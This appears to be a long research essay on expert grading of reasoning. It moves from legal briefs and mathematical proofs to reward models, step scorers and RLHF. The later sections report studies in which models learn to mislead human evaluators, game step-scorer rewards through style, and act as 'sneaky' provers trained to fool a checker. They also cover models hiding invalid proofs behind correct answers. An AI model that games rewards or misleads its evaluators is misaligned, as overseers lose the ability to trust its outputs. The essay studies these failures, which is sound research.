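Many legal tasks, including most of the transactional work in JudgmentBench, never lead to a court decision that could serve as a standard independent of graders' tastes. Where there is a decision, it reflects much more than the quality of the argument. Sisk and Heise (2015) list influences that researchers have studied, including judges' background and ideology, the nature of the parties, and how far an appeal court must defer to the court below.

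A court's decision may reveal little about which side wrote the better brief, the written argument that each side gives the court. Suppose that the side with the stronger case wins 80% of the time when the briefs are equally good, and that having the better brief adds 5 percentage points to either side's chances. The side with the better brief then wins 85% of the time if it has the stronger case and 25% if it has the weaker one. If it is equally likely to have either case, it wins 55% of the time overall. An evaluator who used the court's decision as the answer key would pick the worse brief as the better one in 45% of cases.

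The key can also make briefs look more important than they are. If good lawyers attract clients with strong cases, so that the better brief is on the stronger side 80% of the time, it wins 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 25% = 73% of cases. Most of that comes from the match between lawyers and clients, since the better brief would win 68% of the time even if briefs had no effect on judges.

In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) used the text of briefs to predict who would win summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Citations to precedent predicted wins better than the other features of text and style they tested. They suggest that good lawyering may come down to good legal research. But a side with the law in its favour has more helpful precedents to cite, so the citations may partly measure the strength of the case.

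Research on appeals has not produced a clearer link. Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, studied civil appeals in three federal courts and found no evidence for the common belief that short briefs are more persuasive. They describe the relationship between what courts receive and what they decide as still "opaque". Even a clear relationship would not show how good a brief's reasoning was, because a court can accept the conclusion for reasons not in the brief.

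## Mathematicians grading written proofs

A mathematical proof sets out the reasoning step by step and is also what the mathematician was trying to produce, whereas the outcome of a court case may reveal little about the lawyers' arguments. Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is valid, because a reader who rejects a step can often give a counterexample. Mathematics is therefore where researchers have the best chance of detecting whether experts reward reasoning that only looks like an expert's.

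A short proof can still read well and fail:

> **Claim.** Of all triangles with a perimeter of 3, the equilateral triangle has the largest area.
>
> **Proof.** Take any triangle with this perimeter that is not equilateral. It has two unequal sides, *a* and *b*. Replace both with their average and keep the third side, *c*. The perimeter stays the same. By Heron's formula, the area is the square root of *s*(*s* − *a*)(*s* − *b*)(*s* − *c*), where *s* is half the perimeter. The factors *s* and *s* − *c* do not change, and the product (*s* − *a*)(*s* − *b*) grows, because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The new triangle therefore has a larger area, so the original was not the largest. This holds for every triangle except the equilateral one, so the equilateral triangle has the largest area.

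Every statement in the proof is true, including the conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow. The same reasoning would show that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every other one has a larger square and so cannot be the largest. Both arguments assume that a largest one exists. A standard theorem about continuous quantities proves this for triangles, but the proof never mentions the theorem.

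A grader who checked only the final result would pass this proof, and so would one who checked whether each statement was true but not whether it followed from the earlier ones.

### Five thousand proofs marked right or wrong

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why, without knowing which model had written it. They could consult an official solution if there was one. The grading instructions, which the researchers had revised after a pilot with about 300 proofs, specified how many omissions and small mistakes a correct proof could contain.

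After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, they also received a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini without a verdict. This could have made them more likely to agree with the model. Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Since about 43% of all the proofs were correct, the judges would agree on 0.43² + 0.57² = 51% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.80. For the heart surgeons who rated models' advice, kappa was 0.13 at best.

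From the 90.4%, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, which gives *p* = 5%

This treats wrongly passing a proof and wrongly failing one as equally likely. But the researchers found that most disagreements came from an error that one judge had overlooked, so the mistakes mostly run in one direction. Suppose instead that judges never reject a sound proof, that 57% of proofs are flawed, and that a judge misses the flaw with probability *m*. Then the two disagree only when exactly one of them misses it:

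0.57 × 2*m*(1 − *m*) = 0.096, which gives *m* = 9%

On that assumption, a single judge would pass about one flawed proof in eleven. The real figure could be higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error count as agreeing.

These judges also checked the reasoning in solutions that reached the right final answer, using 112 problems with a numerical or similar answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on final answers. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Roughly a third of o3's right answers came with an invalid proof. Uesato and colleagues had found a similar but much smaller gap on school arithmetic.

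Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a warning that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

The corpus was also used to test whether a reference answer helps a grader, though only with LLM judges. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs without the official solution and 89.0% with it, and no judge improved significantly after seeing it. Expert solutions helped the judge far more in Zhou and colleagues' medical study, probably because a valid proof can take an entirely different route from the official one. The official proof also may not reveal the flaw in the proof being graded.

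Comparison helped here too, as it had with the attorneys, but only partly. The researchers had o4-mini write eight proofs of each problem and then choose the best. Without selection, a proof was valid 26% of the time. Scoring the proofs one at a time raised this to 36%, and comparing them in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. More than half of the tournament winners were still invalid. A tournament produces a winner even if all eight proofs are wrong, so winning does not by itself show that a proof is valid.

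### Missed errors and different thresholds

Graders in ordinary university courses miss errors too. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had one graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant grade the same 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The two chose the same rubric item for the quality of the solution 86.67% of the time. When they differed, it was often because one had missed an error.

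The graders agreed more often about the quality of the writing (95.33%), although writing might seem more subjective. The percentages include agreement by chance, so the higher figure could mean only that most students received the same mark for writing.

The researchers also had a grading system built on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, mark the same work. It agreed with the graduate assistants on only 67.33% of solution marks. It tended to find the real mistakes but treat them as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off for leaving out steps that the course allowed students to skip, and for using methods that differed from the instructor's. On the last part of the question, the two human graders agreed with each other 93.33% of the time, but the system agreed with each of them only a third of the time.

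Human experts can also differ over how serious an error is. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) reports marks from three experienced university graders for five models' proofs on 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. Each model answered every problem twice, once with the plain question and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The graders had a reference solution and did not know which model had written each proof. They scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and then each grader decided separately which of their own scores to count as "correct".

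| Pair of graders | Kappa, plain question | Kappa, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Each pair's figure is based on 55 proofs, so a few verdicts can change it noticeably. Still, the averages are below the 0.80 implied by the olympiad judges' agreement, even though these graders always had a reference solution. The half mark is a plausible explanation. The olympiad judges had written rules about how much a correct proof could leave out, while each of these graders had to decide alone whether a nearly complete proof was "correct".

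Long proofs were harder to grade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, averaged 3,976 words per proof with the plain question and 7,611 with the step-by-step instruction, and the graders reported difficulty finding the core of its arguments. GPT-5 averaged 243 and 310 words. The law professors and attorneys had tended to choose longer answers, but these graders showed no sign of that preference. They passed 21% of Gemini's shorter proofs, 18% of its longer ones, and 81% of GPT-5's. The models differ greatly in skill, so these figures do not isolate the effect of length.

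GPT-4o, the LLM judge, was more lenient than the human graders towards some of the weak models. It passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs for the plain question, while the human graders passed 12%. Nader and colleagues suggest that the judge accepted incomplete or insufficiently rigorous proofs. With 11 proofs per model, though, the gap is only one or two proofs.

How much a proof may leave to its reader is partly a convention. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies that treat the same gap differently:

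| What the proof lacks | Olympiad policy | Policy for expert-level proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A routine detail | Minor | Minor |
| A difficult lemma that the proof states, with a coherent outline of how to prove it | Substantial | Minor, unless the grader has verified a reason why the outline fails |
| A whole case that the proof never attempts | Substantial | Substantial |

Two careful graders could therefore find the same gap and reach opposite verdicts. Even under a single policy, they could disagree about the triangle proof. A professional might regard the existence of a largest triangle as a routine detail and supply it almost without noticing. An examiner reading the same argument from a student may suspect that the student doesn't know anything is missing.

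Having a second person grade each proof, or giving graders more time, will catch some overlooked errors but won't settle disagreements about the grading standard. Settling those requires an explicit rule like the one the Open Proof Corpus gave its judges.

### Thirty referees for 39 proofs

Journal referees in research mathematics follow a similar rule, under which a paper can pass with "minor revisions". First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, used the same rule to test AI systems on problems that researchers had solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in June 2026, when four systems attempted ten problems and produced 39 solutions.

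Thirty specialists graded them, most of the work taking place over two days at Harvard. Two or three referees read each solution, which carried a random animal name in place of the system's. They gave one of four verdicts, and an editorial board turned these into a final decision:

| Verdict | What it means | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | Yes |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes |
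| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | No |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | No |

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field correcting the error. If the referees would be confident in the correction without needing to review it, the revisions were minor. The editors also said that a comprehensible, correct solution should never be rated below minor revisions, however badly written or referenced it was.

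By the editors' final decisions, 17 of the 39 solutions passed. The referees' comments on the writing show how often it pointed the wrong way:

| Solution | The writing | The mathematics | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, problem 8 | Generally lucid and readable | The crucial step is missing | Reject |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, problem 5 | Presents itself as a complete proof | Misquotes a theorem at the key point | Reject |
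| UCLA's system, problem 7 | Far too long, with a key term left undefined | Correct | Minor revisions |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, problem 6 | "Not well written", according to one referee | Correct | Essentially flawless |

The solution to problem 8 covered the easy material at length. Where it needed a substantial argument, it contained a vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments, and citations of important but irrelevant works. The systems commonly handled routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A reader who judged rigour by the amount of detail would have been badly misled.

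The misquoted theorem in problem 5 was harder to spot. The theorem guarantees a property only "almost everywhere", but the solution used it as if it guaranteed the property everywhere, which was what the solution had to prove. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. All three referees recommended rejection.

This is some of the clearest evidence that experts can separate correctness from style, but the conditions were favourable. The referees specialised in the exact field of each problem and could ask each other mathematical questions. The editors had told them to give correctness the most weight, and in some comments they compared the AI's argument with the contributors' own solution.

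The referees' exact verdicts varied more than their pass marks. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automated graders out of these solutions. It dropped one error-prone system and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Some of the disagreements hardly mattered. On one solution to problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions". On a solution to problem 8, the referees debated between rejection and major revisions, either of which would have failed it. They thought its unproved claim was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it.

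### Six or seven out of ten

A team led from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built the best system, ProofCouncil, mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The editors passed six of ProofCouncil's solutions. But Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives its score as "six or seven out of 10", saying that some answers were close to the pass threshold.

The editors' account points to another cause. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because repeated errors in OpenAI's service used up its time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone had solved that problem, and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other one, so the editors found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have received an "essentially flawless" rating there. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems in the next round, two more than before, which implies a score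 of seven for June. Referees read and editors passed only six of its solutions in June, so a score of seven gives it credit for a solution to problem 6 that it never produced.

Problem 3, one of the six counted as solved, received only a partial answer. The task was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality always holds. The contributors had proved it only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil showed that it fails for nearly every value above one third and holds for two infinite families of fractions, one of them apparently new. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so a correct and original partial answer counted the same as a complete proof.

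The earlier round left referees to weigh different qualities in a single verdict, but in the October round about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Correctness was scored from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). A blank answer scored zero and a wrong solution could score below zero, which, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation. The same paper warns against pooling the two rounds, since both the problems and the scoring changed, and notes that a "correct" solution could still contain small, easily fixed errors.

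ProofCouncil produced nine correct solutions in October, but about a third of its responses had a negative average score for exposition. Even if its one failure was among them, at least two of its correct proofs must have been badly written. A single overall score would have hidden the difference between correctness and exposition.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof so that its clarity, confident tone or familiar strategy doesn't affect the verdict. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. It would reject the proof about triangles because no rule leads from "every other triangle has a larger rival" to "this triangle is the largest".

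In 2025 this was a severe restriction for AI systems. Dekoninck and colleagues compared results on a collection of university competition problems. The best model for formal proofs solved less than 19% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a valid proof in ordinary prose for almost 83% of those the team evaluated. Anyone who wanted to know what models could prove still needed human graders. Models have since become much better at writing Lean, and some tests now accept only Lean proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* requires a Lean proof or disproof for each of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, so nobody has to referee the arguments.

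Somebody does have to check the statement. Here are two ways to formalise the claim about triangles, where *E* is the equilateral triangle and every triangle has a perimeter of 3:

- For every triangle *T*, area(*T*) ≤ area(*E*).
- For every triangle *T* other than *E*, there is a triangle *T*′ with area(*T*′) > area(*T*).

The first statement is what the claim means. The second is also true, and the flawed proof does establish it, so Lean would accept a formal version of that proof. An author who formalized the second statement and called it "the equilateral triangle has the largest area" would have a verified proof of the wrong theorem.

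In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the same point about an earlier set of ten results, and added that a mathematician also has to judge whether a result matters. Comparing statements is usually far less work than refereeing proofs, but it still requires human judgement. A fluent description of a theorem could mislead a reader about what its formal version means.

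A recent computer-checked proof shows that a valid proof can be very hard to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code. The communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone who read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to finish it. A version of 76,000 lines followed on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the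 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The same reader could finish that version in about two weeks, but could still be far from understanding why the hypothesis is true.

Experts could not have rated the original proof, and they didn't need to. Where a formal proof exists, expert grading is useful mainly for judging what mathematicians want from a proof besides correctness. Terence Tao and colleagues (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, address this in a declaration published in September. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. On that view, a proof that nobody can follow is valuable because it establishes that the theorem is true, but it falls short because mathematicians can't easily use its ideas on the next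 problem.

First Proof's referees had similar complaints about correct solutions. One wrote that ChatGPT's proof for problem 6 followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another found the arguments in UCLA's solution to the same problem so interleaved and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line. Poor exposition therefore makes human verdicts on correctness less reliable.

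Mathematicians who use Lean still grade proofs for quality after Lean has checked the logic. The volunteers who maintain Mathlib review each contribution and often ask for a clearer structure, a better-phrased statement or more use of existing theorems. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) collected 218 contributions that reviewers had sent back and later accepted, and had six LLM judges score the first and final versions. Depending on the judge, the accepted version scored higher in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, so the reviewers' preferences are partly predictable. If Lean has accepted both versions, a reviewer who prefers the more elegant one cannot be choosing an invalid proof.

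## Training models on ratings of their reasoning

Developers who train language models on ratings often have no filter like Lean to reject wrong answers first. They collect ratings of a model's answers, then adjust the model so that it writes highly rated answers more often. People can't score every answer during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' scores, and use its predictions as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters like polish, their preference changes what the model writes, as well as distorting comparisons between models.

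### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Keeping only the highest-rated of several answers has a similar but milder effect, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question. Their ratings correlate at 0.5 with correctness, treated here as a matter of degree, and at 0.8 with style. If everything follows a bell curve, the highest of 16 ratings is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in each quality is that figure times its correlation with the rating:

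- correctness: 0.5 × 1.766 = 0.88 standard deviations
- style: 0.8 × 1.766 = 1.41 standard deviations

An answer with those values is more correct than 81% of the model's answers and more polished than 92% of them. Selection has improved the answers' correctness, but it has improved their style more.

This assumes that ratings predict correctness as well among the top answers as among ordinary ones, which may be false. Raters mark down answers with obvious mistakes, so the top answers are the sound ones and those whose mistakes the raters missed. The last two columns below show what happens if the relationship between rating and correctness changes for answers rated more than one standard deviation above average. In one, correctness stops rising with the rating, and in the other, it falls by a quarter of a standard deviation for each further standard deviation of rating.

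| Answers to choose from | Gain in style | Gain in correctness, link holds | Link stops at the top | Link reverses at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 1.62 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

If the link reverses, the best-rated of 1,000 answers is no more correct than one picked at random, though far more polished. Across all answers, the rating would still correlate with correctness at 0.38, so a developer who checked it on ordinary answers might not notice anything wrong. Training can go further than selection, because it can lead a model to write answers unlike any the raters saw.

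### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

In arithmetic, a program can check the final answer, so the prose doesn't affect the reward. But the reward doesn't depend on the steps either, which is why the model Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers so often reached right answers through faulty steps. In one example, it correctly worked out how many face masks someone uses in two days after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

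In the same experiments, Uesato and colleagues tested a remedy using two kinds of reward model, here called scorers. An answer scorer learned from labels showing whether the final answer was right, and a step scorer learned from people's marks of the first major mistake in a solution. The main model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose one either by majority vote on the answer or with a scorer's help.

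| How the main model learned | How they chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating people | Answer scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward for right answers | Answer scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
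| Reward from the answer scorer | Answer scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The answer scorer reduced faulty steps nearly as much as the step scorer, although its training labels didn't show which steps were wrong. Its judgements of individual steps matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was apparently easier to learn than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can produce a good result, such as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

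Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and about 800,000 step labels. People marked each step positive, negative or neutral based on whether it was correct and reasonable, not whether it sounded like a mathematician. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution.

The step scorer estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores 0.95⁵ = 0.77. If one of the five has a probability of 0.10 instead, the score drops to 0.95⁴ × 0.10 = 0.08. One step that is probably wrong therefore gives the whole solution a low score, whereas the chest-pain note scored at least 8 points on R-IDEA despite a potentially fatal error.

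The step scorer picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It beat both the answer scorer and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. Among the highest-scored solutions, its scores stayed more closely related to correctness than the answer scorer's did. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step scorer chose correctly for 72.9%, the answer scorer for 63.8% and the majority vote for 61.3%.

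The way Lightman and colleagues collected labels may have helped. They mostly showed people solutions with wrong answers that the current step scorer had scored highly, then retrained the scorer on the new labels. People therefore spent their effort on the top-rated answers, where a rating is most likely to fail. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

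The two large scorers had learned from different data, so the comparison between them was uneven. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, labelled by the large step scorer instead of by people, and the scorers trained on step labels still did better. But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions on any of these scores, so their results apply only to selecting among solutions. Uesato and colleagues did train the model on scores, and found little difference between the two kinds. The model trained on the step scorer's ratings got 12.9% of problems wrong and had faulty steps in 3.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for the model trained on the answer scorer's ratings.

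### When the step scorer becomes the target

More recent work is less optimistic about training on a step scorer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that checkable answers made rewards harder to game, but that a learned step scorer makes them easier to game again because it predicts whether a step is right instead of checking. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that step scorers help a model learn which part of a solution to change, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their quirks.

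In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems using only a step scorer's ratings as the reward. The model's ratings rose above 0.9 out of 1, but it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute 43% of the rise in ratings to style.

The scorers had passed an earlier test for style bias. When the researchers reworded or padded ordinary solutions, most scores changed by less than 0.1. A scorer can therefore be insensitive to small style changes in the answers it usually scores and still reward style heavily once a model trains against it. The scorers also judged substance unreliably. One scorer's ratings hardly changed when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question.

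The experiment trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The model probably had little chance of earning better ratings by solving the problems, so making its reasoning look better was easier. A model that could solve half of them might have learned something more useful from the same scorer. But Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger reward models delayed the loss of real quality without preventing it.

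Step scorers have practical limits too:

- **Cost.** In two common test collections, solutions average 7 and 13 steps, so labelling steps takes several times as much work as labelling answers, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). The survey also warns that models can earn reward by adding long but empty steps.
- **Harder problems.** *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step scorers do poorly on mathematics beyond the standard collections, and worse than general language models asked to criticise each step.
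- **Other fields.** *BioPRM* (2026) describes a scorer trained to find faulty steps in biology protocols. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks faulty steps above sound ones, was 84%. Two scorers not designed for such protocols managed 35% and 20%. Even the specialised one missed about 30% of the faulty steps.

One response is to remove human judgement from the labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* mentions recent work that trains step scorers with formal verification tools, which are related to the proof checkers that mathematicians use. It proposes having a program check each step against a declared specification. Persuasive wording can't affect the result, but the check covers only what the specification states. For example, a program can easily confirm that a step produces a date, but not that the date is right.

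### Training on human approval

Many tasks have neither a checkable answer nor step labels, so the reward has to come from people's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training on approval affects people's ability to judge a model. They used programming problems and two-choice questions about long texts because these have known answers, which let them count mistakes.

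Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading questions and had three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. All the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
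|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer trained on verdicts about similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, scorer trained on the public's preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. After training, evaluators in the first setting were wrong more than half the time. Lack of effort doesn't explain the mistakes, since evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

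Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actually being correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. The harm therefore came from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model had received only the beginning of each text. They estimated that 86–88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer. The scorer received none of the text, so it could reward correct answers only by accident, and the model could improve its reward only by arguing better.

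Chandna and colleagues reran the setting based on the public's preferences. They gave both the model and the scorer the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had originally stayed near 50%. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the original failure to improve. The fall in accuracy may have come from the older model or its prompt.

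*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they withheld the text from the scorer on purpose because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. Many rating jobs do work this way, including the attorneys' quick comparisons of legal work. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention either restriction.

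The critique challenges only part of the finding. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how evaluators would have judged the corrected model's mistakes. They found fewer problems with the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short, and would be somewhat surprised if those problems explained most of the effect there. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but their rerun raises doubts about how strong that incentive is when the model can earn approval by being right.

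### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Evaluators can also struggle to judge solutions from a model trained only to get correct answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model. The time limit probably made this worse, since a reader can't get through four versions of a calculation in 45 seconds.

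Their alternative is to reward solutions that are both correct and easy for a weaker model to check. One goal is completeness, which means that the main model's solutions are correct and the checker accepts them. The other is soundness, which means that the checker rejects every wrong solution, even from a model trained to deceive it.

Training alternates between the two models. The checker first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The main model then writes solutions in one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky", and the checker's score counts for or against it:

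| Role | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Plus the checker's score | Minus the checker's score |
| Sneaky | Minus the checker's score | Plus the checker's score |

These rewards apply when the checker scores a solution above the average for that problem and role. Any other solution gets −1. In the helpful role, a persuasive wrong answer therefore gets a lower reward than a mildly persuasive wrong one, whereas a reward based on approval alone would favor the more persuasive answer. The checker trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so the same trick should not work for long.

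Kirchner and colleagues found that people judged the helpful solutions more accurately in later rounds, although only the weaker model checked them in training. By the end, people judged them as accurately as they had judged the original model's solutions, which were easy to follow but more often wrong. The main benefit for readers is therefore that the model's solutions became correct more often and stayed readable.

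The helpful model's accuracy improved about half as much as that of a model trained on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful model and 80% for the model trained on answers alone.

They also tried rewarding the main model only for the checker's score, whether or not the answer was right, which is the closest parallel to training on ratings. In early rounds, the main model's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to get high scores from the checker. Retraining the checker on the resulting mistakes made it harder to fool, but the researchers found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. The human test was a pilot with design flaws, so it is weak evidence either way.

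The checker also has to be the right size. Training worked well when the checker had about a thousandth of the main model's training compute, but became unstable when the checker was ten times smaller than that. When the checker was as large as the main model, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because a model can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker like itself.

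### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another make its working readable. Kim and Lee built this with much smaller models. They first trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a checker while keeping the same final answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. A single model trained for both goals at once got only 22.3%.

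So the tax is not inevitable, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translations better. They report only that the translations became shorter and more structured. They also call the translator "faithful" because its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. But a translator could invent a tidy derivation for an answer that the solver reached in some other way, so matching answers do not establish faithfulness in the usual sense.

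There is some evidence that the reasoning most useful for training a model is not what people find easiest to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events. Each learned from correct answers with one of several kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's raw working, a summary of that working, an explanation written afterwards, or a short program-generated derivation that was correct by construction.

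The raw working produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four. The programmed derivations were among the least useful. People ranked the two the other way round. For each kind of reasoning, 25 crowd workers read five examples and rated them on a five-point scale:

| | Raw working | Summary | Later explanation | Programmed derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
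| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

This does not show that unreadable reasoning is better for training, because the raw working was also longer and may simply have given the models more to learn from. Summaries had to stay under 100 words, and the programmed derivations mainly picked out the relevant facts. Style did not mislead the raters here, since they gave the highest marks to the reasoning that was correct by construction. But Bhambri and colleagues measured how clear people found the text, not whether it helped them catch mistakes, and people do not always find errors best in the format they prefer.

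### Should training reward legible reasoning?

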